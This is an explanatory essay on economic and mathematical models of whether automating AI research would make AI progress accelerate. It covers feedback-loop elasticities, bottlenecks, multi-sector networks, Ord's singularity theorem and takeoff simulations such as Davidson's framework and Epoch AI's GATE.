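AI can speed up its own development by more than one route. Cunningham and colleagues draw these routes as a graph, because a separate equation for each would soon become hard to follow. Each variable is a point, with an arrow to every variable it helps to produce. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity.

Their basic graph has two loops. One runs directly from algorithmic efficiency to the speed of algorithmic progress, as in Jones's equation, and its strength is 1 − β. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster.

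The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.3 per cent, the core loop has a strength of 0.6. Progress accelerates by itself when the strengths of the loops add up to more than one. If β is 0.5, the direct loop contributes 0.5 and the total is 1.1. If β is 0.7, the direct loop contributes 0.3 and the total is 0.9. These are the same two cases as before, and the condition for acceleration is again λ > β.

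Unlike the equation, the graph does not require constant elasticities, so a modeller can measure their current values and tell whether progress is accelerating now without knowing the full formula that relates intelligence to research. In a note published by METR, two members of the team identify the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

### Full automation is neither enough nor necessary

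Fully automating AI research does not guarantee that progress takes off. In the case with β at 0.7, AI does all the research, with no human input to wait for, and the growth rate still falls. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Many later writers assume that progress takes off once AI research is fully automated, and this case is a counterexample.

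Automation still matters in such a case. If the AI systems provide ten times as much research labour as the people they replace, and λ is 0.6, progress immediately becomes about four times as fast. It then loses 7 per cent of its pace with every doubling of efficiency, and returns to its old rate only after efficiency has risen a millionfold. If efficiency was tripling every year before automation, that rise would take about seven years, instead of nearly 13 at the old rate. Under the formal definition this whole period is a slowdown, even though progress is faster than it was before automation. Nobody knows whether algorithms have that much room to improve.

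Nor do people have to leave research altogether before it can accelerate. Suppose that human and AI labour combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that AI has a weight s in the total. One per cent more efficiency then speeds up progress by sλ per cent through the core loop, so the condition becomes

$$s\lambda > \beta$$

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, AI's weight s has to exceed five sixths. If s is one half, the loops add up to 0.8, which is less than 1, so progress slows down unless someone keeps adding researchers or compute. A smaller β would lower the threshold for s.

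Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish what AI could do from what laboratories let it do. They call AI research automatable once AI can match, at equal cost, the improvements human researchers make. Even then, regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the work for some time.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" obscures these distinctions. METR notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and others for progress without human involvement. An AI company could truthfully announce recursive self-improvement in the first sense while its feedback loops were still far too weak to cause super-exponential growth.

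### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

Researchers can't tell whether a proposed change to an AI system works until they train a model with it, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows while the compute for experiments stays fixed, more and more of them will be waiting for results.

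The production function with an elasticity of 0.5 shows what this does to the growth rate. Let N be AI labour, which rises in step with algorithmic efficiency, and E a fixed amount of experimental compute. Research effort is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1/N + 1/E}$$

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3. N starts at 1 and E is 10, so compute is plentiful at first.

| Efficiency compared with the start | Strength of all loops together | Growth rate compared with the start |
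|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Growth speeds up until efficiency has risen tenfold, then slows. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, growth is about half as fast as it was at the start. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone who measured the feedback loops at the start would correctly find self-sustaining acceleration, but would be wrong to assume that it would continue.

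Whether AI research has such a low elasticity is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate how easily labour and experimental compute can replace each other was inconclusive.

The scarce input may be something other than experimental compute. It could be human labour, if AI systems can write and test code but lack judgment about which problems are worth the effort. It could also be the compute needed to run the AI researchers. Researchers disagree about whether data could limit progress. Some argue that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, in which case data will not hold up progress. Others think that most of what is called algorithmic progress consists of better data. Filtering the text that a model learns from may help only once, but AI systems may be able to produce the exercises used later in training.

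The compute for training is a more awkward case, because it may determine which algorithms are useful at all. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but any further improvement in A does nothing until T grows. They cite evidence that past progress has strongly favoured large training runs. However, researchers may have looked for algorithms of that kind precisely because compute kept growing. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would look for different ones.

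A spurt can also happen because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each of which takes half the compute, and AI finds better methods for one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Some steps also have a ceiling. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

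METR has tested how quickly such gains run out. It had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers collaborate to train as fast as possible. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to human effort fell much more slowly, with each 1 per cent of extra speed costing an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and NanoGPT is a small, heavily optimised target, so the test is weak evidence of how agents would do on an entire research programme.

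METR's note says that none of the evidence for these bottlenecks is overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An input that limits progress now might stop doing so if AI learns to do without it. In the formula for shared research, a shortage of human labour lowers s as AI labour becomes abundant, while automating more tasks raises it. Whether s rises or falls depends on which happens faster.

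Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, a free online game with a companion tool for exploring the models, lets readers change the elasticities. Its settings are meant for teaching rather than prediction.

### Narrow and broad capability

So far capability has been a single quantity, but an AI system that gets better at AI research may not improve equally at nursing or law. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability in two. Narrow capability is whatever helps to find better algorithms, and broad capability is whatever raises economic output. Only narrow capability is part of the core loop, so algorithms could improve ever faster with little effect on the economy.

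For broad capability to accelerate as well, improvements in algorithms must keep carrying over to it. Suppose the loops add up to 1.1, so algorithmic efficiency is accelerating. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.2 per cent, perhaps because useful data about nursing are scarce. Subtracting 0.2 from 1.1 gives 0.9, which is below one, so growth in broad capability slows even as progress in algorithms speeds up.

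The line between narrow and broad acceleration is less clear in practice. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration would plausibly cover many tasks whose answers are easy to check, including mathematics and most programming, and these tasks have economic value of their own. A narrow system might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly make it a broad one. Still, they consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would also be harder to see in economic statistics than a broad one.

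### Several research sectors, and the money to pay for them

AI can also contribute to research outside software, for example by designing better chips, which can run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. The paper uses "explosive" to mean super-exponential, whatever the yearly growth rate.

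Two sectors are enough to show why the links matter. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Effect on | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Speed of chip progress | +0.3% | +0.7% |

Neither sector would accelerate alone, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below one. Software falls short by 0.2 and chips by 0.3. Together, the two accelerate if the product of the links between them is larger than the product of these shortfalls. Here the product of the links is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the product of the shortfalls is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so progress accelerates in both sectors. If each link were only 0.2, their product would be 0.04 and progress would slow down.

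For any number of sectors, the condition is

$$\rho(M) > 1$$

M is the table of effects, and ρ(M) is its dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the strength of the whole network. You can find it by starting with a small improvement in every sector, using the table to work out the effect on each, and repeatedly feeding the results back in. After enough rounds, the effect on every sector changes by the same factor each round, and that factor is ρ(M). It is about 1.05 in the example and 0.96 with the weaker links.

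There is evidence that such networks exist. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr used the citations in 1.8 million US patents to map which fields of technology built on which between 1975 and 1994. The map, combined with patent growth in the fields that others drew on, strongly predicted where innovation took place after 1995. But the paper measured links between human inventors, so it cannot supply the numbers for M once AI does the research.

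The network of Davidson and colleagues also has an economic loop in which technology raises output and some of that output pays for more research. This loop exists without AI. In the model by Le Van and colleagues, old ideas can directly hinder new ones, but they also make the economy richer, which pays for more research. If 1 per cent more knowledge directly lowers the production of new ideas by 0.2 per cent but raises it by 0.5 per cent through research budgets, the net effect is a gain of 0.3 per cent. If the hindrance outweighs the effect of larger budgets, innovation can swing between high and low periods, though the parameters that produce complicated swings are used to test the theory and are not estimates.

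AI strengthens the economic loop because buying AI researchers is much faster than raising and training human ones. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* contrasts this with an ordinary economy, in which output pays for capital and capital produces output, but diminishing returns to capital prevent explosive growth.

Cunningham and colleagues work out what the condition on ρ(M) means for AI. With some of the elasticities grouped together, it becomes

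$$\frac{ac}{\beta} + yt + \frac{aye}{\beta} > 1$$

Each letter apart from β is the percentage gain that follows from 1 per cent more of something:

- a is the gain in AI capability from better algorithms
- c is the gain in the speed of algorithmic progress from more capable AI
- y is the gain in output from more capable AI
- t is the gain in capability from more training compute and data
- e is the gain in the speed of algorithmic progress from more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers

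The term ac/β is the core loop. In yt, capable AI earns money that buys training compute and data, which make AI more capable without any new algorithm. In aye/β, the money buys compute for research. Davidson and colleagues say that growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns to ideas, represented here by β. A larger β weakens ac/β and aye/β, the two loops that run through algorithms.

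In the earlier case that failed, β was 0.7. If a and t are 1, and c and e are 0.6, the core loop comes to 0.86, which is too weak to accelerate progress alone. If 1 per cent more capability raises output by 0.05 per cent, the total is 0.95. If it raises output by 0.1 per cent, the total is 1.04 and progress accelerates. A rather weak effect on output can therefore be enough when the core loop is already close to one. If only narrow capability improves, however, y is near zero and the economic terms add almost nothing.

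In one simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate software research fully and other sectors by only 5 per cent, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated at the start.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* draws on related mathematical work by two of the same economists and gives rough odds, based on judgment, that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration. It puts the odds at about 50 per cent for better software alone, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for the production of more chips.

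Output in these formulas can mean the income of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. The loop already operates within a company, which earns money from better models and spends it on chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies still get most of their budgets from investors, who base their funding on what they expect AI to earn. Spending can therefore grow faster than revenue for a time, and could also stop suddenly. Chip prices also rise more when all AI companies buy more chips at once than when a single company does, since one company's purchases have little effect on the price.

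The condition also leaves out how long each loop takes. An improvement in software can reach every copy of an AI system within days, while new chips need factories, and new data centres need power and building permission. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower, though they do not say why. As an example of political barriers to AI progress, they report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

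## Models that start from intelligence instead of output

The equations for automated research measure AI by how many researchers it can replace. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion started instead from the intelligence of a single machine. Good argued that a machine far more intelligent than the cleverest person would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

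The argument doesn't specify how much each machine improves on its predecessor or how long each redesign takes. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than the one before, yet none ever gets more than 20 points above the start. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) suggests that intelligent machines would create still more intelligent ones on an ever shorter time scale, but it gives no rate.

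### Solomonoff and Moravec replace researchers with computers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did propose a rate. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. His equations are

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R x \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{4}\, c$$

In the first, yearly spending R buys machine researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the original community halves the cost of computing every four years, and a community twice as large halves it every two years.

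If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. This takes 11 years if R is 0.1 and about 21.5 if R is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because the falling price of computing makes up most of the difference. Solomonoff expected machines equal to 10,000 computer scientists to cost $100 million by about 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from then on (R = 0.1), c would reach infinity around 2036. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

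Solomonoff's model includes neither of the effects that slow progress in Jones's research equation, duplicated effort and ideas that get harder to find. In an afterthought, he also suggested that a machine n times larger would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts would communicate better than people do.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reduced the idea to a few lines. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, each addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = e^W. People add knowledge at a steady pace, which gives an ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their own speed, then

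$$\frac{dW}{dt} = e^{W}$$

and both quantities reach infinity at a finite date. If speed had been doubling every two years under human researchers, that date would come 2.9 years after the computers took over. A later note, Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses the power law directly and finds a singularity for every exponent above 1. Moravec recalled his surprise that merely setting the exponent to 2 had produced one.

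On a mailing list that discussed the equations, Hal Finney objected that diminishing returns and poor coordination would slow such growth. A reply, *Re: Hans Moravec*, raised what it called a more serious problem, that such exercises try to "reinvent fifty years of economic research". The complaint was fair in that the equations omitted forces that slow growth. But as Ord points out, Solomonoff and Moravec had already treated computing power as research labour, as economists now do in their models of automated AI research.

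### Yudkowsky: what does better thinking yield?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to Good's first missing number. He wanted to measure the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind becomes when it works on improving minds, whether through more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms. He objected that earlier equations described technology speeding up in general and did not include a designer that became smarter.

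Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky sorted views about AI in the same way. If returns are low, self-improvement stalls. If they are slightly above break-even, AI speeds up growth much as past technologies have. If they are far above break-even and the AI can reinvest quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

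The reactor also shows why Good's second number matters. Its k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. Yudkowsky calculated that with the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each round of fission is the same in both cases, and one doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, but growth is 1,200 times faster without the delay.

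His main evidence on returns came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one.

Yudkowsky also inferred from brain size that better brain "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a more efficient way to think evolves, the body can either keep the same ability with a smaller brain or use more energy on a larger one. If extra thinking brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk, but they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This argument establishes only the direction of the effect, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. It also concerns reproductive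 success, which a small advantage in cleverness may raise out of proportion to what that cleverness could achieve in research.

Yudkowsky found mixed evidence in chess. Exponential growth in computing power raises a given program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, only linearly. Better programs, however, had made a large difference. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky also noted that the number of transistors on computer chips doubled faster than the cost of research and factories. But he considered faster hardware less important than better algorithms, and used Moore's law mainly because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones.

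These cases follow different curves. Yudkowsky wanted to write equations for the causes behind them rather than pick one curve as the model for AI, and to state explicitly which historical facts would rule out which equations. He proposed first formalising each side's view separately, then putting the views into a common framework, and finally working out a probability for each outcome. He left all three stages as an open problem, and thought an early attempt would probably end in "Dunno".

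Even a rough attempt shows why the formal step matters. Let S be the total effort that has gone into improving a mind, and I the intelligence that results, with I = S^p. Natural selection adds to S at a steady pace. A self-improving AI adds to it at a pace proportional to its own intelligence, which gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = p\, I^{\,2-1/p}$$

If p is 1.5, the exponent is 4/3 and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. If p is 1, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. If p is ½, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Yudkowsky read the evolutionary record as linear or moderately better than linear, and conceded that stronger selection for intelligence could explain the apparent acceleration. In this simple version, his best evidence therefore puts p at or somewhat above 1. Exponential growth at a computer's pace could still be extremely fast, but the evolutionary record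 does not show how fast.

Yudkowsky's measure has no unit either. In the version of the fizzle he describes, w units of thinking yield an improvement of log w, so a thousand units yield 6.9. Counting the same work in units a thousand times smaller gives 13.8. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *New report*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, saying it was unclear what units cognitive work came in.

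### Ord: a singularity needs ever shorter generations

Ord's 2026 study concentrates on the time each improvement takes. In the power law, dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this need not hold for other equations. If the speed of progress is some other function f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

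Here 1/f(A) is the time that each further unit of capability takes at level A. If these times add up to a finite total and f(A) never falls to zero, there is a singularity. The total is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A log A, although growth in the second case is still super-exponential. Capability might then start at 10 and square itself every period, giving 100, 10,000 and 100 million, without ever becoming infinite. Such growth could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose, in proportion to its logarithm. Super-exponential growth without a singularity is rare among smooth equations, and duplicated effort or a shortage of easy ideas can easily rule it out.

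When Ord drops the assumption that progress is smooth, capability normally stays finite over any finite period. An AI system cannot help to build its successor until it is ready for use, so the feedback runs in steps. The nth step adds capability ΔA_n and takes time T_n, which Ord calls the generation time. If every generation takes a year, only five can pass in five years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end, however large the gains. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

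Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirement. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other.

| Time per generation (years) | Change in capability per generation | Singularity? |
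|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Squared | No |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … | Multiplied by 2^A | No |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | One point added | Yes, after 2 years |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … points added | No, total gain stops at 2 points |

In the second row, the length of each generation shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to produce a singularity. A thousand generations take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total time grows without limit. The third row has a singularity even though each generation adds only one point.

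Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model shows what a minimum generation time does. As in Yudkowsky's 2008 example of researchers who run on the newest chips, each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. Doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on reach infinity after

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Moravec's equation gives 2.9 years for the same starting pace, because each small gain immediately speeds up further gains. Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months.

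| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

Growth has become exponential, at 16-fold a year. The two columns are identical up to 3.75 years, so no one could tell them apart before then by measuring speed alone.

Ord considers a minimum of this kind very likely. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that gives it tasks, but these affect only a small part of what makes AI research productive and would soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore sketches a path where progress is at first exponential at a human pace, speeds up while generation times fall, settles into a much faster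 exponential, and levels off as the AI nears some limit. That limit could come from the hardware, the type of algorithm or the training data, and could be far below the greatest intelligence possible.

Progress can still be fast without a singularity. If the minimum in the example were a week instead of three months, speed would double 52 times a year. Even if AI only made research ten times faster and the shape of the curve stayed the same, a decade of progress would happen every year. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerous.

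People who track AI usually quote doubling times, which can make a singularity seem near even when none can occur. If a laboratory releases one model a year, with successive improvements of 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. A singularity would require the generation time to shrink too, but it is still a year.

### More labour or greater intelligence

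In the growth-theory models of automated research, a rising A means more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. He treats the labour models as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably do so where that brought larger gains. How much the distinction matters depends on whether many ordinary minds can do the work of one exceptional mind. Yudkowsky cites Kasparov's win in an online match against a huge team of players called The World, but chess may be unusually hard to divide among many players.

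Putting intelligence itself in the equation requires a scale to measure it on. One of the two obstacles Ord finds is that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Many treat it as ability across a wide range of tasks, while the AI researcher François Chollet argues that it is how efficiently a system learns new ones. An AI model that needed a thousand times more training data than another to reach the same scores would be equally intelligent by the first definition but far less intelligent by Chollet's.

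Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them on a scale. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which twice the strength means twice the odds of winning. Chess programs that gain a constant number of Elo points a year therefore grow exponentially stronger by that measure. So the diminishing returns to computing power that Yudkowsky found in chess depend partly on the scale. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points, then by the usual formula each doubling also raises the odds of winning by a third.

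So progress can be super-exponential on one measure but not on the logarithm of that measure. The choice between them does not affect whether progress is heading for a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. This is an advantage of Ord's threshold, but the threshold concerns what happens in the limit, which no finite set of data can show.

Some measures can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI system fails at 4 per cent of a set of tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite in the fourth year because the system has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord argues that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.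 The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

### What generation time adds, and how to measure it

Of the concepts in this line of work, generation time is the easiest to use, because it comes in months and needs no scale of intelligence. It also fits into growth theory without difficulty. Ord notes that a modeller can make today's progress depend on the AI of some time ago. The simplest example is

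$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 7\,A(t - T)$$

where T is the delay in years before an improvement starts to help research. Once growth settles down, A rises about 1,100-fold a year with no delay, 110-fold with a delay of one month, 24-fold with three months and 4.6-fold with a year. The quality of the research is the same in all four cases. A model that leaves out the delay can therefore be badly wrong about the pace long before anything approaches infinity.

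The theorem itself matters less in practice, since hardly anyone expects a literal singularity. Its model of one generation following another is also too simple for a real laboratory, where improvements to code, training methods and chips overlap and each has its own delay. A single figure for generation time may therefore describe a laboratory poorly. Even with this overlap, a singularity remains impossible if every loop has a minimum time, because running several loops at once cannot fit infinitely many rounds into a finite period.

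Release dates give only a rough measure of generation time. OpenAI took about six years to go from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5 in 2025, or about two years per generation, and released GPT-6 Astra about a year later. This apparent halving depends partly on what the company calls a new generation and when it chooses to release it, and people did most of the work behind the earlier models. A more useful measure would be the time between a laboratory's staff starting to use a model in their research and starting to use a successor that it helped to build, but outsiders cannot observe this. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

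Such reports could reveal a minimum interval between generations before anyone reached it. Suppose the first interval is 24 months. If the whole interval halves each time, the next two are 12 and 6 months. If only the time above a three-month minimum halves, the next two are 13.5 and 8.25 months. Real intervals would be less regular, but a laboratory could also divide each one into experiments, training and testing, and see which part had stopped getting shorter.

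Capability data alone are weaker evidence. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent is super-exponential and would imply a singularity under a power law. But Ord points out that if the rate instead keeps rising by ten points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never reaches infinity. He still counts an elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below one as some evidence against, but he would also want to know how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall.

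## Simulations that join AI trends to growth equations

Growth theory has equations for what happens once machines take over a given share of tasks, but none for when AI will be able to do those tasks. Three simulations model that timing with measures made for AI, such as training compute or the time horizon, and take most of their other equations from economics. The earliest is Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The other two are Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which revises the model behind AI 2027, a widely read story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

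| Model | Parts from growth theory | Parts made for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Research equations for chips and software, task model of production | Compute needed to automate all tasks, and to automate the first 20% |
| GATE | The same, plus investment that responds to expected returns | The same two thresholds, and a trade-off between training and running AI |
| AI Futures Project | Research equation for software | Time horizon needed to automate coding, research taste |

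### Davidson: a distance and a speed

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He estimated the time as a distance divided by a speed.

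The distance is measured in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson's best guess was that, with the algorithms of 2020, it would take 10³⁶ computing operations to train an AI able to do all cognitive tasks and 10³² to train one able to do 20 per cent of them. The distance between the two is a factor of 10,000.

Davidson considered a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, because the evidence is weak and conflicting. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more 300-fold increases might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brain size suggest about two. A brain 10 per cent larger is associated with roughly 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, an extrapolation that Davidson calls heroic.

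The speed of crossing the gap depends on better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets for the biggest training runs. Davidson fitted the standard research equation to past data on chips and algorithms. Each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. When faster-growing training budgets are included, effective compute would rise by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap would take eight years.

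That calculation leaves out the help AI gives along the way. Davidson's full simulation uses the task model to include this help, and AI does a growing share of both research and ordinary production.

| Version | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Distance divided by speed, without help from AI | 8 |
| Full simulation, without help from AI | 12 |
| Full simulation, with best guesses for every input | 5 |
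| Median of 10,000 runs with inputs drawn at random | 3 |

In the random runs, the middle 80 per cent of results lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Davidson uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about two thirds. At that value, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by at least 2 and at most 8. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the maximum would be about 2.7. An economist could therefore accept all of Davidson's figures for AI and still get a slower takeoff. However, Davidson ranks the strength of bottlenecks in research only sixth among the inputs that affect the takeoff.

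Davidson ranks the compute needed for full automation first, the size of the gap second and the penalty for duplicated research third. In the random runs, the median date for full automation was 2043. When he lowered the middle of the range for required compute from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ operations, the median date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. The simulation cannot estimate the required compute, so Davidson took his main range from Bio Anchors, an earlier report that estimated it partly by comparing AI with brains.

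If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap slows the takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI systems start to help with research earlier.

The 2043 date is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency would at first double only every two and a half years, which he called conservative. He calculated that a less cautious figure would bring the date forward by two to five years. The lowest rate that Cunningham and colleagues collected is much faster than his assumption, at threefold a year, or a doubling every seven and a half months.

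Davidson himself also noted that the simulation has no delay between developing an AI system and using it, and that it leaves out training data. Spending on AI speeds up once AI can readily automate 6 per cent of tasks, a rule he called hacky. In the median result, world output doubles in about eight months by the year before full automation, which he thought much too fast because of the missing delays. After using his judgment to adjust for such problems, he kept a median takeoff of three years but put a 10 per cent chance on more than 20 years and another 10 per cent on less than about four months. Kannegieter reviewed the framework and offered five independent arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them.

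### GATE: spending becomes a choice

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's simulation and put it online so that readers could enter their own inputs (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). Epoch AI's own model, GATE, keeps Davidson's two thresholds but replaces his rule for spending.

Let C be the effective compute behind the most capable AI system, T the amount needed for full automation, and Δ the gap in orders of magnitude. Between the start of the gap and T, the share of tasks that AI can do is

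$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\left(1-\frac{\log_{10}(T/C)}{\Delta}\right)$$

where f₀ is the share already automated at the start. Below the gap the share stays at f₀, and above T it is 1.

Suppose Δ is 4, f₀ is close to zero and C has reached 10³⁴. AI can then do half of all tasks if T is 10³⁶, all of them if T is 10³⁴, and almost none if T is 10³⁸. An error of a factor of 100 in T is enough to change the forecast this much, and the uncertainty about T is much larger than that.

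Epoch AI sets f₀ so that spending on compute in the model matches its actual share of world output. Nobody can set T in the same way, because no AI system has reached it.

The automated tasks then enter a production function with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Compute spent on running AI supplies "digital workers" for each automated task, and using more of it per task can make up for some missing training. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much compute per task has the same effect as training the system with ten times as much. Once AI can do every task, investment can buy labour, and growth approaches the Y = AK case of the task model.

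The main addition from economics is a planner who divides output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Spending on AI therefore rises because automation will be worthwhile, and the modeler doesn't have to set a date or trigger for the increase. But the planner knows in advance how much compute full automation needs, and counts all the benefits of research, including those a private company could not capture. Epoch AI warns that the model's predicted growth may be substantially too high as a result.

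Users can correct for this with two settings. One reduces the returns to research that the planner takes into account. The other makes the planner unsure whether automation will stop short of 100 per cent, which tends to delay investment. Even with that uncertainty, the true path in the model still ends in full automation. A user who doubts that machines will ever do the last tasks has to set T too high for the model to reach.

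GATE includes several physical and economic constraints. The cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the pace of expansion, and about 30 per cent of the stock wears out or becomes outdated each year. Heat limits usable compute. But the model omits training data and the appearance of new kinds of work. It also holds total factor productivity constant, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine or materials. This makes the modelled growth slower than it might be.

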